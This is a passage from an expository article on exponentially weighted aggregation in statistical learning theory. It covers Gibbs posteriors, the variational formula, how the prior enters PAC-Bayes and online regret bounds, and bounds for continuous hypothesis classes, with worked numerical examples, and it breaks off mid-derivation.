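# Exponential weights and prior mass in generalisation bounds

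## What are exponential weights, and what does the prior do?

Exponential weighting combines many candidate predictors into one. Each candidate starts with a prior probability, loses weight exponentially as its errors accumulate, and contributes to the final prediction in proportion to its remaining weight. The method belongs to statistical learning theory, which studies how well a predictor fitted to past data will do on new data. Results in this field are usually generalisation bounds, which are upper limits on future error. For exponentially weighted predictors, these bounds depend on the logarithm of one over the prior probability of the good candidates. The number of candidates or adjustable parameters affects the bounds only through that logarithm.

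### Hypotheses, losses and risk

The data consist of n examples, each with an input and a correct answer, such as a photograph and its label. A hypothesis h is one candidate rule for predicting the answer from the input. (In Bayesian statistics it is one candidate probability distribution for the data.) A loss function scores each prediction. In classification the loss is usually 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and in regression it is often the squared difference between prediction and answer. L(h) is the total loss of h on the n examples. The training error r(h) = L(h)/n is the average loss, and the risk R(h) is the expected loss on a new example from the same source.

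A learner can compute the training error r but not the risk R. For a hypothesis chosen in advance, and examples drawn independently from one distribution, r(h) is an unbiased estimate of R(h). Suppose instead that someone tests a hundred rules on ten yes-or-no questions and keeps the best, and that the rules' answers amount to independent coin flips. The chance that at least one rule makes two mistakes or fewer is above 99%, yet every rule has a risk of 0.5. The winner's training error is no longer an unbiased estimate of its risk because the selected hypothesis depends on the sample, as Catoni (2007) points out in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*. Any bound on the risk of a selected hypothesis therefore has to allow for the selection, and the prior determines the size of that allowance.

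### The Gibbs posterior

The prior π is a probability distribution over hypotheses that the learner fixes before seeing the data. After n examples, the learner gives hypothesis h the weight

ρ_η(h) = π(h) exp(−ηL(h)) / Z, where Z = Σ π(g) exp(−ηL(g)) and the sum runs over all hypotheses g.

Dividing by Z makes the weights add up to one. When the hypotheses form a continuum, an integral replaces the sum and Z = ∫ exp(−ηL) dπ. The distribution ρ_η is called the Gibbs posterior. The learning rate η > 0 sets how strongly each unit of loss lowers a weight. Its inverse, 1/η, is called the temperature because loss corresponds to energy in statistical mechanics, where a Gibbs distribution describes a system of particles at a given temperature. Catoni instead multiplies the training error by a parameter λ, which equals ηn in the notation used here, and so does *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes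 bounds* (Alquier, 2021).

The rest of this section uses an example with three hypotheses, A, B and C, whose prior probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. On ten yes-or-no questions they make 6, 4 and 2 mistakes, so their training errors are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. With η = 0.5, the exponential factors are exp(−3) ≈ 0.050, exp(−2) ≈ 0.135 and exp(−1) ≈ 0.368. Multiplying these by the priors gives 0.0249, 0.0406 and 0.0736, which add up to Z ≈ 0.139. Dividing by Z gives weights of about 0.18 for A, 0.29 for B and 0.53 for C. C has the lowest prior probability but more than half of the final weight, although A and B together still have 0.47.

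The learner can update these weights after each example, without waiting for all ten answers. Because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, it can multiply each weight by exp(−η × loss) and rescale, and the order of the examples doesn't affect the result. When the loss is 0 or 1, the update multiplies the weight of every mistaken hypothesis by β = exp(−η), about 0.61 in the example, before rescaling. *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) describes the rule in this form. If β = 0 (an infinite learning rate) and the initial weights are equal, the rule reduces to the older Halving Algorithm, which discards a hypothesis at its first mistake and follows the majority of those left. That method fails once every hypothesis has erred. When β is above zero, a mistake lowers a hypothesis's weight without eliminating it, so the learner can tolerate noisy data.

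### Bayes' rule and tempered posteriors

Bayes' rule is a special case of the Gibbs posterior formula. Suppose each hypothesis h is a probability distribution p_h for the data, and the loss on an observation x is the logarithmic loss, −ln p_h(x), which is large when h gave x a low probability. For independent observations, the total loss L(h) is minus the logarithm of the likelihood, the probability (or probability density) of the whole sample under h. So exp(−L(h)) is the likelihood, and at η = 1 the Gibbs posterior is the prior times the likelihood, divided by the constant Z, as in Bayes' rule. Z is then the marginal likelihood, or evidence, which Bayesian statisticians use to compare models.

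A learning rate η below 1 raises the likelihood to the power η before multiplying it by the prior, which gives a tempered, or fractional, posterior. At η = 0.5, two observations move the weights as far as one would under Bayes' rule. If the numbers 6, 4 and 2 in the example were logarithmic losses, Bayes' rule would give weights of about 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80, and the weights 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53 would be the tempered posterior with η = 0.5.

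The Gibbs posterior does not require a probability model, so a statistician who wants to predict a median or classify images can put the relevant loss straight into the exponent. Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, see this as a remedy for misspecification, where no distribution in the model matches the source of the data. Ordinary Bayesian inference can then give inconsistent estimates and understate uncertainty, whereas a prediction loss remains meaningful. Bayes' rule fixes the learning rate η at 1, but probability theory does not determine it for a general loss, so the user has to choose it.

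### Averaging the hypotheses or drawing one

A learner can turn the weights into a prediction by taking the weighted average of all the hypotheses' predictions, or by drawing one hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its weight, and following its prediction. Littlestone and Warmuth analyse both methods.

Suppose that on an eleventh question A and B answer yes, coded as 1, and C answers no, coded as 0. The weighted average is 0.47, while a random draw gives 1 with probability 0.47 and 0 otherwise. If the correct answer is 1, the squared loss of the average is 0.53² ≈ 0.28, and the expected squared loss of the random draw is 0.53. The average does better because squared loss is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points. By Jensen's inequality, the loss of the average prediction is at most the average of the losses for any convex loss.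 With squared loss the difference is exactly the variance of the predictions under the weights, here about 0.25, so averaging helps most where the hypotheses disagree.

The guarantee does not carry over to yes-or-no answers scored 0 or 1, where a prediction of 0.47 is not allowed. The natural substitute is a weighted majority vote. In the example, the vote is no, which loses a full point if the answer is yes, while the random draw has an expected loss of 0.53. The vote is wrong only when hypotheses with at least half of the weight are wrong, so its loss is at most twice the expected loss of the draw. Littlestone and Warmuth likewise improve their limiting mistake bound by a factor of two when they replace the binary vote with a random choice.

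Theorems about exponential weights usually concern the average risk under the weights, ρ_η[R], where ρ[f] is the average of a function f under the distribution ρ. This is the expected risk of a hypothesis drawn at random from ρ_η. If the loss is convex, it is also an upper bound on the risk of the averaged predictor, by Jensen's inequality. Alquier treats the risk of a single drawn hypothesis separately, since an unlucky draw can be much worse than the average.

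Averaging can matter a good deal in practice. McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, gives the example of language models for speech recognition, which at the time predicted each word from the previous one or two. Engineers blended predictions based on longer and shorter contexts, and a single structure chosen for its short description performed badly by comparison. McAllester expected averaging to outperform random drawing in general, but left proving a better guarantee for it as an open problem.

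### The variational formula

The exponential is convenient, but a stronger reason to choose it over other decreasing functions is that the Gibbs posterior exactly solves an optimisation problem. Most of the bounds in this field start from that fact.

The problem needs a measure of how far a distribution ρ has moved from the prior. The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is the average under ρ of the logarithm of the ratio of the two:

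KL(ρ‖π) = Σ ρ(h) ln(ρ(h)/π(h)).

For a continuum of hypotheses, the density of ρ relative to π replaces the ratio. If ρ gives probability to something that π rules out, the divergence is infinite. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when ρ = π. Both facts follow from the inequality ln t ≤ t − 1, which is an equality only at t = 1. Setting t = π(h)/ρ(h) and averaging under ρ shows that −KL(ρ‖π), the average of ln(π/ρ), is at most the average of π/ρ minus 1. This bound is at most zero, so the divergence is at least zero.

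The variational formula states that

−(1/η) ln ∫ exp(−ηL) dπ = min over ρ of { ρ[L] + KL(ρ‖π)/η },

and that the Gibbs posterior ρ_η is the only distribution to attain the minimum.

The proof takes a few lines. Start from the divergence of an arbitrary ρ from the Gibbs posterior. By definition, ln ρ_η(h) = ln π(h) − ηL(h) − ln Z. Substituting this into KL(ρ‖ρ_η), the average under ρ of ln ρ(h) − ln ρ_η(h), gives

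KL(ρ‖ρ_η) = KL(ρ‖π) + ηρ[L] + ln Z.

Divide by η and rearrange:

ρ[L] + KL(ρ‖π)/η = −(1/η) ln Z + KL(ρ‖ρ_η)/η.

The first term on the right does not depend on ρ. The last term is at least zero, and is zero only when ρ = ρ_η. This proves the formula for a finite set of hypotheses, and the same argument works with densities for bounded losses. Alquier traces the finite case to Kullback and the general one to Donsker and Varadhan. Catoni states the full identity, which is more informative than the minimum alone because its last term measures exactly how far any other ρ is from achieving that minimum.

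The quantity to minimise is the sum of the average loss ρ[L], which falls as ρ moves towards the hypotheses that did well on the data, and the penalty KL(ρ‖π)/η, which rises as ρ moves away from the prior. In the example, a learner that ignored the data and kept the prior would have an average loss of 4.6 and no penalty, for a total of 4.6. A learner that put all its weight on C would have a loss of only 2, but the divergence would be ln(1/0.2) ≈ 1.61, and dividing by η = 0.5 gives a penalty of 3.22 and a total of 5.22. Equal weights on all three hypotheses give a total of 4.14. The Gibbs posterior has a lower total than any other distribution over A, B and C. Its average loss is 3.30 and its penalty is 0.65, for a total of 3.95, which matches −2 ln 0.139 on the other side of the formula.

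The learning rate η determines how much the loss counts relative to the divergence. The table shows the calculation for a very small η and a very large one, with η = 1 for comparison.

| η | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Average loss | KL/η | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 4.58 | 0.01 | 4.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 3.30 | 0.65 | 3.95 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 2.47 | 0.92 | 3.39 |
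| 10 | less than 10⁻¹⁶ | about 3 × 10⁻⁹ | almost 1 | 2.00 | 0.16 | 2.16 |

At η = 0.01 any departure from the prior adds a large penalty, so ten answers barely change the weights. The total is close to 4.6, the average loss under the prior. At η = 10 the penalty is small, and nearly all the weight is on C. As η grows further, the total approaches 2, the smallest loss of any hypothesis, and the method becomes empirical risk minimisation, which chooses the hypothesis with the lowest training error. *Aggregation with Exponential Weights is Optimal in Expectation* (Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel, 2026) describes using a higher temperature as hedging, because the learner keeps weight on several hypotheses in case the one with the lowest training error was just lucky.

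Physicists call the left-hand side of the formula a free energy, and Catoni does too. Catoni also describes Gibbs distributions as minimisers of average loss under a constraint on entropy, which is the same trade-off with a fixed limit instead of a penalty. At η = 0.5, the Gibbs posterior in the example has a divergence of 0.32 from the prior. Any distribution with that divergence or less has an average loss of at least 3.30, because otherwise its total would be below the minimum of 3.95.

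### What the prior contributes

It helps to move the prior into the exponent. Since π(h) = exp(−ln(1/π(h))), the weight of h is proportional to

exp(−η [L(h) + ln(1/π(h))/η]).

The prior thus acts as an initial loss of ln(1/π(h))/η for each hypothesis h. At η = 0.5, the initial losses are 1.39 for A, 2.41 for B and 3.22 for C. A starts with an advantage of 1.83 over C, a little less than two mistakes. This initial advantage stays fixed as losses accumulate, so if C kept making 0.4 fewer mistakes per question than A, it would on average catch up after about five questions.

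Because the initial loss is logarithmic in the prior probability, even a drastic cut in that probability increases the loss only moderately. If C had started with a probability of one in a million instead of 0.2, its initial loss would have been 27.6 instead of 3.22. The difference matters over ten questions but is minor over a thousand. If the prior probability is zero, the initial loss is infinite and no amount of data can give the hypothesis any weight.

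The variational formula turns this observation into an inequality. Its right-hand side is a minimum over all distributions, so putting all the weight on one hypothesis h can only give a larger value or an equal one. The divergence of that choice from the prior is ln(1/π(h)). Hence, for every h,

ρ_η[L] ≤ −(1/η) ln Z ≤ L(h) + ln(1/π(h))/η.

The left-hand inequality holds because the penalty is never negative. In the example, comparison with C gives 3.30 ≤ 3.95 ≤ 5.22. With a uniform prior over M hypotheses, ln(1/π(h)) is ln M for every h, so the average loss under the weights exceeds the smallest loss by at most (ln M)/η. Høgsgaard and colleagues use the inequality in this form. It applies in hindsight, since the learner computes the weights from the same losses that the inequality compares. A regret bound needs a further argument because it applies to a learner that must predict before each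 answer arrives.

No prior can make ln(1/π(h)) small for every hypothesis, because the probabilities must add up to one. Alquier notes that a larger set of hypotheses spreads this total more thinly. A learner who expects simple rules to work can give them more prior probability, and McAllester reads ln(1/π(h)) as a description length. If a binary code describes h in k bits, and no codeword begins with another, the learner can give h a prior probability of about 2^(−k), which makes its initial loss about 0.69k/η. With a continuous prior, each hypothesis has probability zero and ln(1/π(h)) is infinite, so the bounds use the prior mass of a whole set of good hypotheses instead.

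Unlike in much of Bayesian statistics, the prior here therefore need not express a belief. The derivation did not assume that nature picks the right hypothesis from π, and McAllester stresses that guarantees of this type hold whatever the relation between the prior and the source of the data. A poor prior makes the guarantee weaker but not false. At least in the basic theorems, the learner must choose π without looking at the sample. Otherwise it could select a hypothesis using the sample and then put all the prior probability on it, which would remove the allowance for selection from the formula even though selection had taken place.

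### Origins

The method emerged separately in several fields. In online learning, where a learner predicts one answer after another and makes no assumption about how the data arise, Littlestone and Warmuth developed the Weighted Majority Algorithm in conference papers of 1989 and a journal article of 1994. Vovk's *Aggregating strategies* (1990) gave a construction that covers both that algorithm and Bayes' rule. DeSantis and colleagues had already analysed Bayesian mixtures under logarithmic loss from this competitive point of view, as Vovk recounts in *Competitive On-line Linear Regression* (1997). The second line of work, PAC-Bayes theory, concerns random samples and risk. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct" and refers to guarantees that hold with high probability over the draw of the sample. Shawe-Taylor and Williamson published an early analysis in 1997, and McAllester proved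 the first PAC-Bayes bounds in 1998 and 1999. In *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (1999), he aimed to combine an informative prior with guarantees that hold for every distribution of independent examples. Catoni made the Gibbs posterior and its temperature central to the theory, first in lecture notes that include the chapter *Gibbs estimators* (2004) and later in the 2007 monograph. In *The Many Faces of Exponential Weights in Online Learning*, van der Hoeven and van Erven (2018) showed that many standard online methods are exponential weights with a suitable prior and a suitable substitute for the loss. For example, online gradient descent, which repeatedly moves a parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the latest loss, corresponds to a Gaussian prior and a straight-line approximation to each loss.

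## Why does exponential weighting do well on any sequence of data?

In each round t of online learning, every hypothesis (often called an "expert" in the literature) makes a prediction, the learner combines these predictions into its own, and then the learner sees the correct answer. Each hypothesis h incurs a loss ℓ_t(h), and the learner incurs a loss ℓ̂_t. The answers may follow a fixed rule, come from a random source, or come from an opponent who reacts to the learner's earlier predictions. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, prove bounds that hold in all of these cases.

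Without a random source, the risk R(h) is undefined, and an opponent can choose data on which every hypothesis does badly. Any guarantee therefore has to compare the learner's loss with that of the hypotheses. The regret against a hypothesis h is the learner's total loss over n rounds minus the total loss L(h). *How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1997) compares the learner's expected number of mistakes on yes-or-no predictions with the number made by the best hypothesis on the same sequence. Low regret does not by itself imply low error on new data, which also requires the examples to come from the same source.

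The Halving Algorithm shows where the logarithm comes from. Each mistake by the learner eliminates at least half of the remaining hypotheses. If one of the N hypotheses never errs, it is never eliminated, so with N = 1000 the learner can make at most nine mistakes. The general proof uses the total weight instead of the number of remaining hypotheses, and it doesn't need a perfect hypothesis.

### Following the total weight

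Let L_t(h) be the loss of h over the first t rounds, and let

W_t = Σ π(h) exp(−ηL_t(h)).

At the start W_0 = 1, and after n rounds W_n is the constant Z of the Gibbs posterior. The learner enters round t with the weights ρ_t(h) = π(h) exp(−ηL_{t−1}(h))/W_{t−1}, so the round multiplies the total weight by

W_t/W_{t−1} = Σ ρ_t(h) exp(−ηℓ_t(h)).

The mix loss of the round, m_t, is −(1/η) times the logarithm of this ratio. The ratios multiply to W_n, so the mix losses add up to −(1/η) ln W_n. Since W_n is at least as large as any one of its terms, this sum obeys the inequality already found with the variational formula. For every h,

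m_1 + … + m_n = −(1/η) ln W_n ≤ L(h) + ln(1/π(h))/η.

The left-hand side is now a sum over rounds, which makes it possible to compare each term with the loss that the learner incurred at the time:

regret against h ≤ ln(1/π(h))/η + Σ (ℓ̂_t − m_t).

The prior's contribution stays fixed however long the sequence is. Whether the regret grows with n depends only on the gap ℓ̂_t − m_t, as Jun and Ohn (2026) also stress in *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation*.

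On the eleventh question of the earlier example, where η = 0.5 and hypotheses with 0.47 of the weight were right, the mix loss is −2 ln(0.47 + 0.53 exp(−0.5)) ≈ 0.467. The squared loss of the weighted average, 0.28, is well below the mix loss, but the expected loss of the random draw, 0.529, is 0.062 above it.

Bounding W_n below by a single term gives a looser result than necessary when several hypotheses do well. If 100 of 1000 equally weighted hypotheses share the lowest loss L, then W_n is at least exp(−ηL)/10, and ln 10 ≈ 2.3 replaces ln 1000 ≈ 6.9 in the bound.

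### Logarithmic loss

With logarithmic loss and η = 1, exp(−ℓ_t(h)) is the probability that h assigns to the observation. The mix loss is then minus the logarithm of the weighted average of these probabilities, which is the logarithmic loss of a learner that predicts with the weighted average distribution. The gap is therefore zero in every round. The learner's total loss is −ln W_n, and its regret against h is at most ln(1/π(h)) for every n and every sequence. The regret equals this bound when h is the only hypothesis that assigns positive probability to the observed data.

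This bound also applies to data compression, because a distribution that gives the data probability p corresponds to a code that uses about log₂(1/p) bits for that data. *Worst-Case Bounds for the Logarithmic Loss of Predictors* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2001) relates the regret to the redundancy of a universal code, which is its extra length compared with the best code in a class. With 1000 equally weighted distributions, the mixture needs at most about 10 bits more than the best of them, regardless of the file's length.

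The regret bound depends on the number of hypotheses only through its logarithm, so the class can be very large. In *Online monotone density estimation and log-optimal calibration*, Hore, Wang and Ramdas (2026) mix a finite set of step-shaped densities to compete with the best non-increasing density on an interval. With up to about √(n/ln n) steps each, the logarithm of the number of densities, the approximation loss and the regret are all of order √(n ln n). Their theorem requires densities bounded above and away from zero, and observations that are neither too close together nor too near the right-hand end of the interval.

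### Exp-concave and mixable losses

For other losses the gap need not be zero, but curvature can keep it from being positive. A loss is exp-concave for a given η if, for every possible answer y, exp(−ηℓ(z, y)) is a concave function of the prediction z. Write z_h for the prediction of h and z̄ for the weighted average. Jensen's inequality gives

exp(−ηℓ(z̄, y)) ≥ Σ ρ_t(h) exp(−ηℓ(z_h, y)).

Taking logarithms and dividing by −η gives ℓ̂_t ≤ m_t. The regret against h is therefore at most ln(1/π(h))/η, which does not depend on n because η is constant.

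For squared loss, the second derivative of exp(−η(z − y)²) in z has the same sign as 2η(z − y)² − 1. If predictions and answers lie in [0, 1], they differ by at most 1, so the function is concave for every η up to 1/2.

Comparing variances also gives the value 1/2. For small η, the mix loss is lower than the average loss under the weights by about η/2 times the variance of the losses. Under squared loss, a learner that predicts the weighted average of the predictions has a loss lower than the average loss by the variance of the predictions. On [0, 1], squared loss changes at most twice as fast as the prediction, so the variance of the losses is at most four times that of the predictions. The mix loss is therefore lower than the average loss by at most about 2η times the variance of the predictions, and the learner's loss is no higher than the mix loss if η ≤ 1/2. Under absolute loss, |z −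 y|, averaging does not lower the loss when all the predictions lie on the same side of the answer, because the loss is linear there.

Exp-concavity asks more than the proof needs, since it requires the plain average to have a loss no greater than the mix loss. A loss is mixable for η if, for any weights and any predictions of the hypotheses, some prediction z satisfies

ℓ(z, y) ≤ −(1/η) ln Σ ρ(h) exp(−ηℓ(z_h, y)) for every answer y.

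Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, calls the rule that produces z a substitution function. Vovk's Aggregating Algorithm predicts with such a rule. *Non-stationary Online Learning for Curved Losses* (2025) points out that an exp-concave loss is always mixable with the same η, because the average can serve as z. The regret bound is still ln(1/π(h))/η.

Squared loss on [0, 1] is mixable up to η = 2, four times the value for the plain average. Let m(0) and m(1) be the mix losses that would result from the answers 0 and 1. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's substitution rule amounts to predicting

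z = 1/2 + (m(0) − m(1))/2,

cut off at 0 or 1. Suppose that hypotheses with 90% of the weight predict 0 and the rest predict 1. At η = 2, m(0) ≈ 0.045 and m(1) ≈ 0.753. The plain average, 0.1, has a loss of 0.81 if the answer is 1, which is more than the mix loss. The substitution rule predicts about 0.146, with a loss of 0.729 if the answer is 1 and 0.021 if it is 0, so it stays below the mix loss in both cases.

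The difference between the two conditions depends partly on how a learner encodes its predictions. Kamalaruban, Williamson and Zhang (2018) show in *Exp-Concavity of Proper Composite Losses* that, for binary losses that reward honest probability forecasts, changing the scale of the predictions can make any mixable loss exp-concave with the same η. The choice of what to average can also greatly affect which η works, as in logistic regression, where a linear function of the input determines the probability of each class. If the inputs have length at most Z and the parameter vectors have length at most D, a learner that averages parameters has an exp-concave loss only for η of order exp(−ZD), according to Orabona, while one that averages the predicted probabilities can use η = 1.

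Absolute loss is not mixable for any η. Orabona proves this with an example on the interval [0, 1] that puts half of the weight on the prediction 0 and half on 1. Whether the answer is 0 or 1, the mix loss is −(1/η) ln((1 + exp(−η))/2), which is less than 1/2. Any single prediction z has a loss of z if the answer is 0 and 1 − z if it is 1. These losses add up to 1, so one of them is at least 1/2 and therefore exceeds the mix loss.

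### Bounded convex losses

Without curvature, the proof has to put an upper limit on the gap. For losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's lemma supplies one. It states that if a random variable X lies between a and b, then for every real s,

ln E[exp(sX)] ≤ s E[X] + s²(b − a)²/8.

To prove this, we treat the left-hand side as a function of s. Its value at s = 0 is 0, and its slope there is E[X]. Its second derivative is the variance of X after reweighting its distribution by exp(sX). A variable in [a, b] is always within (b − a)/2 of the midpoint, so its variance is at most (b − a)²/4 under any distribution. The result then follows from Taylor's theorem.

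Now let X be the loss of a hypothesis drawn from ρ_t, and set s = −η. The lemma shows that the average loss under the weights exceeds the mix loss by at most η/8. For a convex loss, the weighted average prediction does at least as well as this average, so

regret against h ≤ ln(1/π(h))/η + ηn/8.

The random draw satisfies the same bound in expectation even if the loss isn't convex, provided the answer does not depend on the current draw. In the eleventh question, the gap was 0.062, just below η/8 = 0.0625.

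A larger η reduces the prior's contribution to the bound and increases the other term. With N equally weighted hypotheses, η = √((8 ln N)/n) makes the two terms equal and gives a regret of at most √((n ln N)/2). The table compares the bounds for N = 1000.

| Loss | Learner's prediction | η | Regret bound, n = 10,000 | Regret bound, n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex, between 0 and 1 | Weighted average | √(8 ln N/n) | 186 | 1,858 |
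| Squared, on [0, 1] | Weighted average | 1/2 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| Squared, on [0, 1] | Substitution rule | 2 | 3.45 | 3.45 |
| Logarithmic | Weighted average distribution | 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

Even the weakest of these bounds limits the excess to 0.019 per round at n = 10,000 and 0.002 at n = 1,000,000.

### Why no learner can do much better

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that √(n ln N/2) is the best possible bound for absolute loss, including the constant, when n and N are large. If fair coin flips determine the answers, and each hypothesis predicts 0 or 1 by its own flips, then every learner and every hypothesis has an expected total loss of n/2. But the hypotheses' totals vary with a standard deviation of √n/2, and the smallest of N such totals lies about √(2 ln N) standard deviations below the mean. The learner's expected regret is therefore about the product of the two, √(n ln N/2). The worst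 case is at least as bad as the average, so for every learner some sequence produces at least this much regret. The approximation is slightly too large for moderate N. With 1000 hypotheses and 10,000 rounds, the expected regret in this construction is about 162, against the guarantee of 186.

The best hypothesis here was lucky, and the learner could not have identified it in advance. The outcome is different under squared loss, because the learner can predict 1/2 in every round and lose only 1/4 each time. Over 10,000 rounds that adds up to 2,500, while the luckiest of the 1,000 hypotheses loses more than 4,800. Even for mixable losses, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi report that no learner can improve on the bound (ln N)/η, with the largest admissible η, as N and n grow.

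In the coin-flip construction, every hypothesis does badly. For convex losses between 0 and 1, if the best total loss L* is small and the learner knows it beforehand, a suitable η reduces the bound to √(2L* ln N) + ln N. For L* = 100 and N = 1000, this is about 44, regardless of the number of rounds.

### Countable classes and Solomonoff's mixture

The weight-tracking proof requires the prior probabilities to add up to one but doesn't depend on the number of hypotheses, so it also works for an infinite list. No prior can give equal probability to every hypothesis in an infinite list, so the bound has to differ from one hypothesis to another. For a mixable loss, the learner's total loss is at most the smallest value of L(h) + ln(1/π(h))/η over the list.

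Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction is an extreme case of this. Its hypotheses are all the probability distributions over sequences that a computer program can calculate, and the prior probability of a hypothesis h is proportional to 2^(−K(h)), where K(h) is the length in bits of the shortest program for h. Under logarithmic loss, the total regret against h is then at most K(h) ln 2 plus a constant that does not depend on h or the length of the sequence.

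The result is easiest to interpret when a deterministic program generates the sequence. The true hypothesis then has zero loss, so if its prior is exactly 2^(−K), the mixture's total loss over infinitely many rounds is at most K ln 2. Every round in which the mixture gives the next symbol a probability of 1/2 or less adds at least ln 2 to that total, so this can happen at most 1000 times for a sequence with a 1000-bit program. Since 1 − u ≤ −ln u, the same bound applies to the sum of the probabilities that the mixture gives to wrong symbols. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) states the bound in this form.

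If the source is random but computable, Solomonoff's theorem bounds the total expected squared error of the predicted probabilities by ln(1/π(h)), where h is the true distribution. *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences* contrasts this result with the minimum description length principle, which selects one model instead of averaging over models. Selection also converges to the truth, but its general convergence rate is exponentially worse.

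Hutter proves in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* that no other predictor can have significantly smaller loss bounds, and argues that prior weights of 2^(−K) are optimal. No program can calculate the mixture, as *The New AI* notes, so a practical learner has to use a smaller list. K also depends on the programming language.

### Choosing η without knowing n

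For logarithmic, exp-concave and mixable losses, the loss function determines η, so the learner does not need to know the number of rounds n in advance. For bounded convex losses, the choice η = √(8 ln N/n) requires knowing n. One remedy is the doubling trick, which divides time into periods of doubling length and restarts the learner in each with the right η for that period. According to Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, this multiplies the bound by √2/(√2 − 1) ≈ 3.41, which raises it from 186 to about 635.

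Restarting discards the information in the weights. A learner that instead lowers η gradually, using η_t = √(8 ln N/t) in round t, has regret at most 2√(n ln N/2) + √(ln N/8) for every n. In the example, this bound is about 373. Not knowing n in advance therefore roughly doubles the regret bound.

Unequal prior probabilities make η harder to tune. The ideal η for competing with h is √(8 ln(1/π(h))/n), which differs between hypotheses, and the learner doesn't know in advance which one will be best. Fixing η = √(8/n) avoids the choice but gives a bound of (1 + ln(1/π(h)))√(n/8), which grows linearly with ln(1/π(h)) instead of with its square root. If η falls over time, the initial loss ln(1/π(h))/η also grows during the run, most of all for improbable hypotheses. In *Prediction with Expert Advice by Following the Perturbed Leader for General Weights*, Hutter and Poland reported that nobody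 had yet proved bounds for arbitrary priors when η adapts to the current loss. They analysed a different method, Follow the Perturbed Leader, which adds random noise to each hypothesis's total loss and follows the hypothesis with the smallest result.

### Combining Bayesian learners when the data change

A single hypothesis is a poor standard of comparison if the data change over time. Exponential weights can also adapt slowly, because a hypothesis with heavy early losses may have almost no weight left when it becomes the best one. The fixed-share method corrects this by redistributing a small fraction σ of the total weight equally among all K candidates after each round, so that each candidate starts the next round with at least σ/K of the total. Better bounds are possible if the best candidate keeps switching among a few favourites. *Tracking a Small Set of Experts in Online Convex Optimization*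 (2026) describes a guarantee of order m ln N + k, up to logarithmic factors, for k switches among m of N candidates under a mixable loss, so returning to an earlier favourite adds less to the bound than switching to a new one.

Jun and Ohn apply fixed share to whole Bayesian learners. Each of K learners has its own prior, learning rate or method of approximation and maintains its own distribution over parameters. A second layer of exponential weights, with learning rate γ, mixes these distributions. The regret then depends on how the second layer scores a learner. If the score is the average loss under the learner's distribution, the regret over any interval of T rounds is of order √(T ln(KT)) for bounded losses, with γ and σ tuned to the interval. If the score is the annealed loss, −(1/γ) times the logarithm of the average of exp(−γ × loss), the regret over the interval is at most

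(ln(K/σ) + 2Tσ)/γ.

With ten learners, γ = 1 and σ = 1/1000, this is about 11 for an interval of 1000 rounds. With the same σ, it rises to 209 for 100,000 rounds, so choosing σ still requires a rough guess of how long a stable period will last.

Like logarithmic loss, the annealed score has the faster rate because the annealed loss of the mixed distribution exactly equals the mix loss of the K learners, whatever the underlying loss function. But the annealed loss is never more than the average loss and can be well below it, so a low annealed regret does not guarantee a low average loss. Jun and Ohn therefore keep the average-loss score, despite its slower rate, for adjusting the width of prediction intervals, where the loss consists of straight segments.

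They use the annealed score to predict a function of unknown smoothness from noisy observations, this time with a fixed source and no sharing. Each learner assumes a different degree of smoothness, and about log₂ n learners cover the range. For n = 10,000, there are 14 learners and the aggregation penalty is ln 14 ≈ 2.6 over the whole run. The mixture achieves the best possible rate for the true smoothness, up to logarithmic factors.

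## What replaces the number of hypotheses when there are infinitely many?

The regret bounds so far contain ln(1/π(h)), which is infinite for every hypothesis under a continuous prior, such as a uniform prior on the bias of a coin. But a continuum usually contains many hypotheses that predict almost as well as the best one, and together these can have positive prior mass. This mass replaces the 1/N that each of N equally weighted hypotheses would have.

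### Restricting the prior to good hypotheses

Let A be a set of hypotheses with π(A) > 0, and let π_A be the prior restricted to A and rescaled to add up to one. Relative to π, the density of π_A is 1/π(A) inside A and zero outside. Its logarithm is therefore the same constant everywhere in A, and averaging it gives

KL(π_A‖π) = ln(1/π(A)).

The variational formula bounds −(1/η) ln Z by ρ[L] + KL(ρ‖π)/η for every distribution ρ. With ρ = π_A, it becomes

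−(1/η) ln Z ≤ π_A[L] + ln(1/π(A))/η.

The left-hand side is the sum of the mix losses. If the loss is mixable for η, the learner's total loss is at most this sum. The earlier bound for a single hypothesis is the case where A contains only h.

Now let A_ε be the set of hypotheses whose average loss over the n rounds is within ε of the lowest in the class. The average of L over A_ε exceeds the lowest total loss by at most nε, so

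regret against the best hypothesis ≤ nε + ln(1/π(A_ε))/η.

For bounded convex losses, the gap between the learner's loss and the mix loss adds ηn/8, as before. The learner cannot know A_ε in advance, because it depends on the whole sequence, but only the proof uses it. The learner's predictions don't depend on ε, so the inequality holds for every ε at once. A smaller ε reduces the first term but also shrinks A_ε, which raises the second.

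The same substitution occurs in PAC-Bayes theory. A bound that holds for M hypotheses at once contains ln M, because the proof adds up M probabilities of failure. Alquier explains that for an infinite class, KL(ρ‖π) replaces ln M.

### From prior mass to dimension

Suppose that d real parameters describe a hypothesis, that the prior has a density bounded away from zero on a bounded region, and that an error of δ in the parameters raises the loss per round by at most a constant times δ. Then A_ε contains a small box around the best parameters, with sides proportional to ε and a volume proportional to ε^d. The prior mass is therefore at least (ε/c)^d for some constant c, and the regret is at most nε + (d/η) ln(c/ε). This expression is smallest at ε = d/(ηn), where it equals

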